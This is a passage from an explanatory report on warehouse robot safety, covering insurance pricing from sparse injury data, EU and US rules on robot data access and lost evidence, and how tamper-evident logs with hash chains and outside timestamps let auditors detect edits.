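None of these announcements states what records a customer must keep to make a claim. The policy contracts may, and Zurich refers customers to them for the terms. The clearest link between data and cover comes from the vendor, YAS. Its *Axonex security-robot fleet* describes a continuous data stream from 100 security robots, which supports extra protection above Zurich's policy for rare, severe failures. As YAS points out, one bad firmware update could disable every robot at once, which is a good reason to monitor the whole fleet. An insurer that priced the 100 robots as independent risks would badly underestimate that loss.

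Testudo, by contrast, promised cover without invasive audits. Its planned policy would pay for injuries that result from interacting with a generative system's output, but the company said it would not yet insure developers that modify a foundation model to build a specific system. That probably excludes most makers of robots controlled by generative models, who would need the cover most.

### Why three claims a year count for so little

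An insurer that wants to price one company's risk usually combines two numbers, the company's own claims rate and the average for similar companies. A common textbook method gives the company's own record a weight Z, called its credibility:

Z = √(n/1082)

Here n is the number of claims the insurer would expect, and the average for similar companies gets the remaining weight, 1 − Z.

The figure of 1,082 claims comes from the insurer wanting a 90% chance that the claim count falls within 5% of its average. If claims occur independently at a steady rate, a count that averages n has a standard deviation of √n. On a bell curve, 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so 1.645 × √n can be at most 0.05 × n. That requires n to be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082. A company with that many claims gets full weight, and a company with fewer gets a weight of √(claims/1,082).

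| Expected claims | Weight of the company's own record |
|---|---|
| 3 (one year) | 5% |
| 15 (five years) | 12% |
| 30 (ten years) | 17% |
| 271 (90 years) | 50% |
| 1,082 (361 years) | 100% |

Suppose similar sites average three injury claims a year, and one warehouse with a new robot fleet has none. Its blended figure is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0, or about 2.85, so its rate falls by 5%. An average site would have a claim-free year about one year in 20 by luck alone, so zero claims is weak evidence that the warehouse is safer than average. As the 3/T bound showed, a short run without a dangerous failure is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

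Real workers' compensation formulas are more complicated and also use the size of claims, but they too give little weight to small employers' own results. Even with the five years of loss history on the Admiral form, other companies' results would determine 88% of the rate for a site like this one.

### Hours by mode and near misses

Injuries are so rare that insurers have a reason to look at data that accumulates faster. Intelligent Insurer's *Autonomous vehicle and robotics risks insurtech nabs $2.5m funding* describes a start-up, Koop, that collects data from robot fleets for underwriting and claims. Consilium's *Autonomous Vehicle Application Form* has a question on whether a safety driver is always behind the wheel, which is a crude measure of operating mode.

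Knowing how many hours robots run in each mode can change an insurer's price considerably. Suppose a fleet runs 9,000 hours autonomously and 1,000 hours under manual control in a year, with one injury in autonomous mode and two in manual. The injury rate per hour is 18 times higher in manual mode. If the site plans 8,000 autonomous hours and 2,000 manual hours next year, it would expect nearly five injuries at those rates instead of three, even though total hours stay the same. An estimate based on only three injuries is very uncertain, but an insurer that knew only the total hours would have no reason to expect any change.

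Near misses are much more common. The fleet of 40 AMRs that made almost 400 protective stops a month would pass 1,082 stops in about three months. The insurer would then know the stop rate precisely, but would learn about injuries only if stops and injuries rise and fall together.

As early as 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. In the Amazon study by Burtch and colleagues, however, robotic centres had more non-severe injuries but fewer severe ones. An insurer that assumed a fixed ratio would have wrongly predicted more severe injuries at the robotic centres.

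However, those two kinds of injury had different causes. A protective stop 5 cm from someone's leg has much more in common with a collision, so it may predict collisions better, but none of the insurers' forms and guides described here offers evidence that it does.

An insurer with enough customers could find out whether sites with more stops per robot-hour have more injury claims. It could compare ten sites with few stops, where it expects 30 claims a year in total, with ten similar sites with many stops. Chance would be very unlikely to explain 60 claims at the sites with many stops, but it could plausibly explain 39, and the insurer would then need several more years of data. The sites would also have to count stops in the same way. Higher premiums for stops would tempt customers to shrink their protective fields, just as a reporting duty would.

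### What Waymo's claims data allow

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has the kind of data that insurers of robots lack. It worked with Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. The human baseline in Waymo (2023) came from more than 600,000 claims over 125 billion miles, adjusted for where the cars drove. Driverless Waymo cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers.

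The study also sorted claims by operating mode. Insurance Journal (2023) explains that a collision during testing counted against the automated system if the system was engaged at any time in the five seconds before impact, or if a human specialist had taken over but the system had created the situation. Both rules serve the same purpose as the 30-second window in NHTSA's crash reports.

Separating the modes also allows the driverless cars to be compared with Waymo's own trained drivers, who covered 14.4 million miles by hand and had 2.22 property damage claims per million miles, a third below the human baseline for those miles. The driverless cars had about 65% fewer claims per mile than these drivers, compared with 76% fewer than the human baseline. Part of the apparent benefit of automation may therefore come from careful fleet management, new vehicles or the choice of routes. A warehouse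 that compares its robots with the average forklift driver could also overstate the benefit of automation if its own drivers were unusually good.

In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues extended the comparison to 25.3 million driverless miles. Human Progress gives the counts.

| | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
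|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 9 | 2 |
| Expected from human drivers over the same distance | 78 | 26 |
| Reduction | 88% | 92% |
| Reduction allowing for chance in Waymo's counts (95% confidence) | 78% to 95% | 72% to 99% |

Even the low end of the injury range is a large improvement, although it is based on two insurance claims that were still open at the time. Swiss Re could estimate the human rate from hundreds of thousands of claims, so almost all the uncertainty came from the Waymo estimate.

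In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety similarly found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police (Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). This reduction is smaller than Swiss Re's but doesn't necessarily contradict it. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) explains that Swiss Re used liability claims as a stand-in for collisions that were the driver's fault, whereas a crash count can include crashes in which someone else hit the car.

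Warehouse robots would need far longer to produce such a result. A site that expects three injury claims a year would take almost nine years to reach the 26 expected claims in the Waymo comparison, and its robots and software would have changed several times by then. Pooling data from many sites would help, but makers and insurers each hold only part of the necessary data. A maker may be able to count robot-hours across all its customers but rarely sees their compensation claims. The insurers that handle those claims charge by payroll and may not know which sites have robots.

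## Who controls the record, and what follows if it is missing?

Several companies may each hold part of the data about a single collision, especially when a warehouse leases its robots. Under an arrangement called robots as a service, the warehouse pays a fee to a vendor that places robots at its site, monitors them remotely, updates their software and maintains them. The warehouse may never receive its own copy of the data.

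### Who holds what in a leased fleet

Suppose a warehouse leases 40 autonomous mobile robots from their maker. An integrator set them up, and another company hosts the fleet software. One robot hits an order picker and breaks her wrist.

| Company | What it probably holds | How the data could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Software versions, fault data, images sent back for training | A server deletes old files on a schedule |
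| Integrator | Safety configuration, field drawings and stopping tests from the installation | The project ends and nobody keeps the folder |
| Fleet-software host | Positions, tasks, zone edits, user logins | The warehouse changes supplier and the host closes the account |
| Warehouse | The robot itself, ceiling-camera video, permits, witness statements | A technician restarts the robot |

An investigator needs the current settings from the robot and the approved settings from the integrator to check whether someone had shortened the protective field. They also need the host's zone history to check whether the robot should have been in that aisle. Any one of these companies can delay the investigation by refusing to provide its records or by being slow to do so.

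Amazon avoids this problem because it designs robots and runs the warehouses, but an injured worker or an inspector then has to get almost everything from the company whose conduct is in question.

### What the lease should settle

In Morgan Lewis' *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse Agreements*, the law firm advises warehouses and the customers whose goods they store to agree who owns the operational data and what happens to it when the contract ends. Another law firm, Foley Hoag, writes for robot makers in Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). It recommends setting retention policies for sensor, telemetry and model data before an incident occurs, and covering data access after an incident in the contract. Neither firm suggests wording, but a usable lease might include terms like these:

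| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Access | The warehouse can download event data from its robots within 24 hours, in a format it can read without the maker's software |
| Retention | Each company keeps data about an injury until the time limit for claims has passed |
| Preservation | One message from the warehouse stops automatic deletion at the maker, the integrator and the host |
| The robot | Nobody restarts or updates it until someone has copied its memory |
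| Exit | The host exports the zone history and logins before it closes the account |

The quarantine term is the one most likely to conflict with the rest of the lease. Morgan Lewis also recommends commitments on uptime and on how fast the supplier responds to outages. If the maker pays a penalty for every idle hour, its support engineer has a reason to restart the robot remotely as soon as possible, which on some robots would erase the scanner's stored scans. The lease should therefore not count time in quarantine as downtime.

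A lease usually binds only the companies that signed it, so the injured picker and her insurer can't enforce these terms.

### A right to data without a contract term

In the EU, a warehouse that leases a robot has some rights to the robot's data even if the lease doesn't mention data. The *Data Act* (2023) has applied since 12 September 2025 to connected products, which include most robots that collect data and can transmit it. A company that leases a robot counts as its user, just as an owner does. The user can obtain the robot's data free of charge from whoever holds it, and can tell the holder to pass the data to a third party, such as an insurer or an independent investigator.

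Article 3, which Eduverse's *Access by design and the user data-access and sharing rights* reproduces, requires makers to design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can get the data easily and securely by default. Anyone who leases out a robot must also tell customers, before they sign the contract, what data the robot generates, where it stores the data and for how long. A warehouse that learns the maker keeps event data for only 30 days can then negotiate a longer period.

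The right has several limits:

- The Act covers data that the holder has or can easily obtain. It doesn't require anyone to keep data, so a request on day 31 may come too late.
- It covers raw and lightly processed data but not information that the holder derives through substantial further work. A scanner's distance reading is probably included. A neural network's score for "person" may not be.
- Small makers are generally exempt, and many robot start-ups are small.
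- The insurer can't make the request itself. If the warehouse fears that the data will show its own mistake, it may not ask.
- If the data identifies a worker, the holder can pass it to the insurer only with a valid legal basis under data protection law, according to Article 5(7) in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

A maker can also refuse to share particular data if it can show that disclosing its trade secrets would very probably cause it serious economic damage despite confidentiality measures. Under Article 4(8), it must decide case by case, give objective reasons in writing and notify the authority, so a general statement that its logs are confidential would not be enough.

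This balance may change. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus package. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) reports that, under this position, holders would disclose trade secrets only after both sides had adopted all necessary confidentiality measures, and links the change to leaks outside the EU. The European Parliament's position is due in February, with negotiations to follow (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

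### When a court orders disclosure

The picker is not the robot's user, so the Data Act gives her no right to its data. Data protection law lets her ask for data about herself, such as images that show her, but not for the robot's safety configuration. She may have to sue the maker to get that.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A maker is liable if its defective product injures someone, whether or not the maker was careless. Software counts as a product, and leasing a product counts as supplying it. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A robot first supplied on 15 December 2026 is therefore covered by the new liability rules, although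 makers don't have to build in the Machinery Regulation's logs until 20 January 2027.

Under Article 9, the claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, such as a plot of speed and distance instead of a file of raw messages. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

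Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm she suffered.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

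A fourth presumption helps claimants in technically complex cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

An insurer that has paid the picker and taken over her claim can use the same rules, because Article 5 covers subrogated claimants, but an insurer that paid for the warehouse's crushed racking cannot, because Article 6 excludes property used only for professional purposes.

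The phrase "at the defendant's disposal" matters for imported robots. If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer, but the importer might truthfully say that it has no logs because they are on the maker's server on another continent. A court could still presume a defect on other grounds, so a careful importer would want a contractual right to the maker's data for its own defence.

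The court can order measures that keep trade secrets confidential during and after the case. German courts can go further and appoint an expert to assess the confidential material, which the other parties can see only through their lawyers (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). An expert could examine a person detector's training data this way without a rival maker, sued in the same case, learning how the detector works.

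German courts can also order third parties, including software suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. The picker could therefore ask for the host's zone history without suing the host. Third parties may refuse in order to protect their own trade secrets. If they fail to disclose, the court can penalise them but cannot presume that the robot was defective.

### Which countries have changed their law

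Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, lists Lithuania as having only started, perhaps because the Lithuanian act doesn't take effect until 9 December.

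Germany published its act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. The Irish government had said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet published a draft.

In a country that misses the deadline, an injured worker generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to add a presumption that the old law lacks. If identical robots injured workers in two neighbouring countries, the maker's failure to produce the log might then help only one of them.

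Countries that have implemented the directive may still have different rules. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the fourth presumption, which makes the presumption easier to use. Reed Smith points out that the directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether the change is valid.

The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, apart from Northern Ireland. The UK's Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

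### The maker has lost the log

Suppose the robot that broke the picker's wrist reached a German warehouse in March 2027 and hit her on 10 May 2028. The warehouse reported the accident to the maker's support desk that day. The maker's server deletes event data after 30 days, and nobody turned this off. In October the picker sues the maker. She has a medical report and a statement from a colleague who saw the robot drive into her without slowing down.

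The court finds the claim plausible and orders the maker to disclose the event data, the safety configuration and the software versions. The maker produces the configuration and the versions, but the event data no longer exists.

The picker argues that the maker failed to disclose relevant evidence, so the court must presume a defect. The maker replies that Article 9 covers only evidence at the maker's disposal, and that deleted data is not. The directive doesn't settle this. A court could well side with the picker, because the maker knew about the injury for a month before the deletion, and because ruling for the maker would let any maker escape the presumption by deleting data quickly.

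She could also rely on her colleague's account, which may be enough to show an obvious malfunction. If the robot should have kept the data for a year, she could claim that it did not comply with the Machinery Regulation. That argument is weaker because the court would have to accept that a rule on logging protects people from collisions.

If the court presumes a defect, it will probably also presume that the defect caused the injury, because a broken wrist is a typical result of a robot failing to stop. The maker then has to prove otherwise, and the missing log may have been its best evidence. Suppose the log would have shown that the picker stepped out from behind a pallet, 0.4 m in front of the robot. An AMR that needs 1.08 m to stop from 1.2 m/s would have hit her even with every part working. With that log, the maker could have argued that the robot met its specification, although she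 might have replied that it was too fast for an aisle with blind spots.

At 100 megabytes per event and $20 per terabyte per month, the maker could have stored the data for ten years for about 24 cents. Ten years is the directive's usual limit for claims, counted from when the product reached the market. Within that limit, the injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The picker could therefore sue in early 2031, long after even the data kept for one year under the Machinery Regulation had been deleted.

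### The same lost log in a US federal court

US product liability also applies to leased robots in many cases. Foley Hoag writes that courts are increasingly willing to apply it to software and to systems sold as a service. The consequences of losing data are different, though. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed lost electronic evidence since December 2015, and a judge who applies it has to work through several questions:

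1. Should the maker have preserved the data because it expected, or should have expected, a lawsuit? The support desk's report of a broken wrist probably meets this test.
2. Did the maker lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps? The committee that wrote the rule didn't expect perfection, as JD Supra explains. But leaving automatic deletion on for a month after an injury report is hard to defend.
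3. Can anyone restore or replace the data? If the warehouse's fleet software holds a copy, the court takes no measures under this rule.
4. Did the loss harm the picker's case? If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting her lawyer tell the jury about the deletion.
5. Did the maker intend to deprive her of the data? Only then can the judge presume that the data was unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the maker.

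*Rule 37(e)* (2015) names the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among the federal appeal courts that had found negligence could be enough for the severe sanctions. Allman (2024) describes the new test as specific intent, which even gross negligence doesn't meet. The reasoning is that someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably knew it would hurt their case, whereas someone who forgets to change a setting may have lost evidence that would have helped it.

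| Why the log is missing | Likely result under the EU directive | Likely result under US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| The maker deleted it on schedule before hearing of the accident | No presumption from the loss alone | No measures |
| The maker knew of the accident and let the deletion run | The court may presume a defect | Measures to cure the harm, without a presumption |
| The maker deleted it to keep it from the picker | The court will very probably presume a defect | A presumption, a jury instruction or defeat |
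| The maker has it but refuses a court order | The court presumes a defect | Sanctions under another part of Rule 37 |
| The warehouse lost the only copy | No presumption against the maker from the loss | Usually no measures, because the warehouse is not a party |

A US warehouse is often not a party to the lawsuit because workers' compensation generally protects employers from being sued. If the lease leaves the only copy of the event data with the warehouse and that copy is lost, the maker may therefore face no penalty under Rule 37(e).

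The rule also covers only electronic data. If the maker's technician throws away the damaged scanner, older law applies, and in some circuits negligence may be enough for a severe sanction. Many lawsuits over robots are in state courts, which have their own rules on lost evidence.

The EU presumption doesn't depend on intent, so it applies more easily to careless makers, though they can still rebut it. The American rule is more lenient when data is lost by accident, but a deliberate loss can end the case. For a maker that sells in both markets, the simplest policy is to save the data as soon as anyone reports an injury.

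### Reasons to record or share less

Workers would have good reason to object if their company recorded everything and kept it for ten years, as it might do to be safe in court. If 40 warehouse robots each save an image every 10 seconds for 16 hours, they produce about 230,000 images a day. If one image in 20 shows a person, that is more than 11,000 pictures of staff a day. Even a log without images can show who restarted which robot, how long they took and when they were away from their station.

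EU data protection law requires companies to have a lawful reason for collecting personal data and to delete it when they no longer need it. A stricter law on algorithmic management, the Platform Work Directive, bans companies from tracking workers when they are off duty and requires them to consult workers' representatives before introducing automated monitoring. But it covers only work organised through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, so an ordinary warehouse employee has to rely on general data protection and employment law. By late November 2026, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had put the directive into national law, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

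Surveillance can also make the record worse. If supervisors use restart logs to discipline slow operators, the operators have a reason to share one login, and an investigator then can't tell who restarted the robot. A site can limit the problem by keeping only the images recorded around events, replacing names with codes, and barring managers from using the safety log to judge performance. But investigators then lose the images of ordinary days that they could compare with the accident.

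Logs can also reveal trade secrets. A maker's logs may show its detection thresholds, and a warehouse's logs may show how many orders a particular customer ships. A burglar could use a fleet map and its timestamps to learn which aisles are empty at night. Remote access to logs could also give attackers a way into the robot unless the designers make it read-only. The Data Act lets the user and the holder restrict access when it could undermine the product's legally required security and seriously endanger people.

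### Should lawyers run the investigation?

Companies also worry that a frank analysis of an accident will be used against them in court. An engineer who writes "we knew the field was too short" may help prevent another injury but cause the company to lose the current lawsuit. In a white paper described by ACCESS Newswire, Reed Smith and the software company Haven Safety AI propose two separate processes. Routine safety work would stay open, and its documents would be ordinary business records. After a severe incident, or when a lawsuit is a credible risk, lawyers would direct the investigation, restrict access and keep the files in a separate workspace, so that legal privilege might protect them from disclosure.

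The paper also responds to a February 2026 ruling by a federal court in New York, *United States v. Heppner*, which held that a set of AI chats was not privileged. The court's reasoning suggested that the result might have differed if a lawyer had directed the use of the AI tool. A safety manager who asks a chatbot to explain a robot's log could therefore create a document that an injured worker's lawyer can read.

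One objection to the proposal is that severe accidents often have the most to teach. If an AGV's forks strike someone because its protective field doesn't cover the fork tips, every site with that AGV needs to know within days, but a lawyer trying to protect privilege would share the finding with as few people as possible. Almost any injury also carries some risk of a lawsuit, so a cautious company could send nearly everything to the lawyers. Both organisations behind the proposal have a commercial interest in it, since Haven sells software that separates the two processes and Reed Smith sells the legal advice.

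Legal privilege may also protect less than companies expect. In the United States, it covers confidential communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a robot's event data doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer collected it. Investigations that a company would have carried out anyway for safety reasons may not be privileged either. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged.

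It would be better to separate the documents by content than by how serious the accident was. The safety team would keep the event data, establish what happened and tell every affected site what to change. Lawyers would advise separately on who was to blame and whether to settle. A US company can usually fix the fault without creating evidence against itself, because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Many courts don't extend that protection to the report that led to the repair, so the jury could still see the engineer's sentence about the short field.

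## What should a governance record contain, and why would a sceptic believe it?

A maker that saves its log still has to persuade an opponent that nobody has changed it. Suppose the maker in the case of the picker's broken wrist had kept the event data, and it showed her stepping out from behind a pallet. Her lawyer would ask who could have edited the log since May, because the maker owns the server, the log and the software that reads it.

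Governance records are even more open to this objection, because much of their content is human decisions that no sensor measured. A useful record covers the facts an opponent will ask about, in a form the opponent can check without trusting the company that kept it.

### One complete entry

The entry below expands the invented near miss in aisle 12, where AMR-17 stopped 0.6 m short of a worker.

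| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | Is an earlier entry missing? | 20,433 |
| Time | When, and by whose clock? | 3 June 2027, 14:32:08.1, site time server |
| Robot identity | Which machine? | AMR-17, serial number 4471-0093 |
| Software version | Which program was running? | 5.2.1 |
| Model version | Which trained network was running? | Person detector 3.4, file digest 9be0 |
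| Safety configuration | Which protective fields and speed limits applied? | A41F, read from the scanner |
| Operating mode | Who controlled the robot? | Autonomous |
| Authorising person | Who allowed it to be there? | Supervisor S-04, in entry 20,391 |
| Rule in force | What did the site require? | Site rules version 9: aisle 12 open to robots, maximum 1.5 m/s |
| Decision | What did the robot plan to do? | Detour around a person detected at 1.7 m |
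| Override | Who or what changed that? | Safety scanner switched off the safety output |
| Outcome | What happened? | Standstill 0.6 m from the object, no contact detected |
| Event data | Where is the detail? | File E-0603-17, digest 51ac |
| Recorder | What wrote this entry? | Site gateway G-1 |
| Previous hash | Does it fit the entry before? | d07b |

The recorder should read the safety configuration directly from the scanner. A value copied from the fleet database would show only the settings that the site's staff believed were on the robot.

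The restart gets its own entry, with the name code of the operator who checked the aisle. If the worker reports the next morning that the robot brushed her ankle, the site adds another entry that refers to entry 20,433, without changing the original. Readers can then tell what the site knew at the time.

No published standard seems to specify these fields for warehouse robots. The closest models are audit formats for AI software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight. Many of these formats are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed.

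*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) records an override as a code for the person, the reason, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. The last part is especially useful for robots. If entry 20,433 left out the planned detour, a reader would see a successful stop and miss that the AI layer would have kept moving.

### Permission at a given moment

A robot's permissions can change within an hour. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, therefore propose recording every change in permission, including grants, restrictions, withdrawals and expiries. An auditor can replay the changes to establish what an agent was allowed to do at any point.

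Suppose S-04 clears AMR-17 for aisle 12 at 13:55. A maintenance lead closes the aisle to robots at 14:10 and reopens it at 14:25. The robot had permission when it stopped at 14:32, but would not have had it at 14:15. If the site recorded only the clearance, the robot would appear authorised all afternoon.

Permission can also pass through more than one party. S-04 may allow the fleet software to send any of six robots into the aisle, and the software then picks AMR-17. In the format Kühlewind and Birkholz sketch, a separate delegation entry records who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. An auditor could then tell whether the instruction was bad or the fleet software exceeded a good one.

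The timing of each entry also matters. Sharif's format labels each entry as written before, during or after the action. The recorder must enter a refusal beforehand, because an entry written afterwards is weak evidence that anyone enforced the refusal. But a dishonest recorder could label a late entry as early, and an auditor would need outside evidence of the time to detect this.

Sharif had software agents based on language models in mind, and one of the draft's rules doesn't transfer well to robots. It requires the recorder in a high-risk system to write an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database. A robot changes the outside world whenever its wheels turn, so a site could sensibly apply the rule to whole tasks, such as entering an aisle, but a protective stop must never wait for a log entry.

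### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code under SHA-256, the function Sharif uses.

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

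h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, and the first entry starts from a fixed value. Since h(5) depends on h(4), which depends on h(3), the latest hash depends on every entry so far.

Suppose a different robot, AMR-22, hits a worker half an hour after a technician shortened its protective field. Someone at the warehouse later changes entry 3 to read "T-09 cleans the scanner". The hashes below are invented and have four characters instead of the real 64.

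| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:00: S-04 clears AMR-22 for aisle 7 | 3f9c | 3f9c |
| 2 | 08:05: AMR-22 starts in autonomous mode | b21e | b21e |
| 3 | 10:40: T-09 loads configuration C18D, with a shorter protective field | 70da | c6f1 |
| 4 | 11:12: AMR-22 hits a worker | e5b8 | 0d37 |
| 5 | 11:20: O-22 switches AMR-22 to manual mode | 19c4 | 8a52 |

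An auditor checks the chain by recomputing it from the top:

1. From b21e and the edited entry 3, the auditor gets c6f1. The log still contains 70da, so the edit is exposed.
2. If the editor has also replaced 70da with c6f1, entry 3 passes. Entry 4 now gives 0d37 instead of the stored e5b8.
3. If the editor has replaced that hash too, entry 5 gives 8a52 instead of 19c4.
4. If the editor has replaced all three hashes, every entry passes.

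Someone who edits one line in a file will therefore get caught, but an owner who holds the whole log can recompute the rest of the chain. An ordinary computer could do this in minutes at most, even for a log with millions of entries. After that, the only sign of the edit is that the chain ends in 8a52 instead of 19c4, and nobody will notice unless someone outside the warehouse has a copy of 19c4.

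Deleting the end of a log is even easier. If the owner removes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three still pass verification without any recomputation, and the log no longer records the accident. Sharif's sessions end with a closing entry, so a missing one should raise suspicion, but an owner who can write to the log can add a new one.

An unaltered log can also fail the check. If one program writes a distance as 0.60 and another reads it as 0.6, the hashes will differ. Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability Conformance*, reports a trial in which two independently written programs agreed on only a minority of the shared test cases, partly because of a condition that neither side had stated. Operators should test the auditor's software on the site's log format before a dispute, while a mismatch can still be treated as a bug.

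### Closing the gap with outsiders

A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Its value depends on who holds the secret key. If the warehouse signs its own log, it can also sign an edited version. If the maker's recorder signs each entry with a key that the warehouse can't use, the warehouse needs the maker's help to rewrite the log. The maker would willingly help in some disputes, for instance if both companies wanted to hide the shorter field from an insurer.

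The robot specification RCAN uses a simpler method, an HMAC, which is a hash that also depends on a shared secret. RCAN's *Conformance Test Suite v1.2* requires that changing one record invalidates the chain from that record onwards, and that an auditor with the secret can check an exported log offline. This protects the log against a technician who can open the file but doesn't know the secret, but the warehouse could still give its insurer a forged log, because anyone who can check the chain can also forge one.

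The recorder can also send its latest hash to an outside time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement that it received this hash at a certain time. If the warehouse does this every hour, the 11:00 statement contains 70da, which covers entries 1 to 3. Nobody can later obtain an 11:00 statement for a different hash, such as c6f1, so a change to those entries can be detected.

Entries 4 and 5 are unprotected until noon. The warehouse could use those 40 minutes to change entry 4 so that AMR-22 appears to have been under manual control when it hit the worker. A recorder that sends its hash immediately after every protective stop or hard impact would shorten the gap, but only for events that the robot detects.

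A warehouse could also keep two logs from the start of the day, get genuine timestamps for the hashes of both, and later produce whichever log looks better. A transparency log makes this much harder because it is a shared list to which people can only add. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, once the log has accepted a record, nobody can deny that it existed in that form, and every auditor who can read the log sees the same history. An auditor who looked would see both competing records for AMR-22.

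The keeper of the shared list may also be dishonest. In *Agent Record* (2026), another IETF draft, independent witnesses check that each new version of the list extends the old one. They countersign it and publish their signatures where the keeper can't change them.

For a warehouse, the cheapest arrangement is probably to send the latest hash to its insurer and the robot's maker. A hash takes 32 bytes, so hourly hashes add up to about 280 kilobytes a year. The hash itself reveals nothing about customers or detection thresholds, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that registering a record still reveals that something happened at that time. A hash sent after every hard knock would reveal each knock, which is a reason to send it to an insurer and not to a public list.

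Hashes also make it easier to delete personal data. The chain can contain an image's digest instead of the image, so the site can delete a picture of a worker without breaking the chain. Sharif's format lets a placeholder replace a deleted entry. But a digest isn't always anonymous. If it covers only a three-digit staff number, anyone can hash all 1,000 possible numbers and find the match.

### Who should write the record?

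Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records of itself are useful for engineering but can't settle a dispute with an outsider. In their design, each party records its own part, and a separate service collects the records and signs them. A company that provides a tool or service records the request it received, regardless of what the agent reported.

In a warehouse, a supervisor's tablet could record the clearance, the fleet software could record the task, and the robot could record the stop. Other equipment could add its measurements. If AMR-22's log shows the robot waiting outside a fire door while the door's controller registers a vehicle passing through, at least one of those records is wrong, and the investigator knows which ones to check.

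Whether two recorders are independent depends on who administers them, who holds their keys and who can write to their storage. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, warns against inferring independence from a different process name, label or signing key. If the warehouse's IT manager has the password for the robots, the gateway and the cameras, one person can change all three records.

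Kühlewind and Birkholz also include attestation, in which the recording environment supplies evidence of what software it was running and how it was configured. In the sample entry, the robot itself reports that it is running version 5.2.1, but a faulty or tampered robot could report that number while running something else. Attestation would help with this weakness.

Kühlewind and Birkholz say the design doesn't yet handle a service that refuses to record what it observed, or operators who collude across every role. The second problem matters most for a company such as Amazon, which could hold every role itself. A copy of the latest hash kept outside the company is therefore more useful in that case than in a leased fleet, where the maker and the warehouse have different interests.

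### An intact record can still be wrong

A hash chain preserves whatever the recorder wrote. If a misaligned scanner measures 1.3 m when the worker is 0.9 m away, the chain preserves the 1.3 m reading. Abak makes the same point about digests, which can show that two pieces of data match but not that either is true. To check the reading, investigators still need evidence from outside the log, such as a tape measurement and the scanner's calibration record.

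The record may also be incomplete. In Negri's blind-spot scenario, the log would have no entry for the worker, yet every hash would be correct.

An entry about a command is also weak evidence of movement. Abak separates seven facts about an instruction such as a stop:

1. Someone or something decided to stop the agent.
2. The software created the instruction and sent it.
3. The instruction left the sender's system.
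4. A rule identified this particular recipient as one that had to receive it.
5. The recipient received it and matched it to the original.
6. The recipient applied it or refused it.
7. Someone observed the result.

Evidence of one fact doesn't establish the next. Suppose a supervisor presses "stop fleet", and the fleet software logs "stop sent to 40 robots". That entry is evidence of only the second fact, or perhaps the third. The site needs a separate answer for each robot, because a reply from AMR-03 is no evidence about AMR-31.

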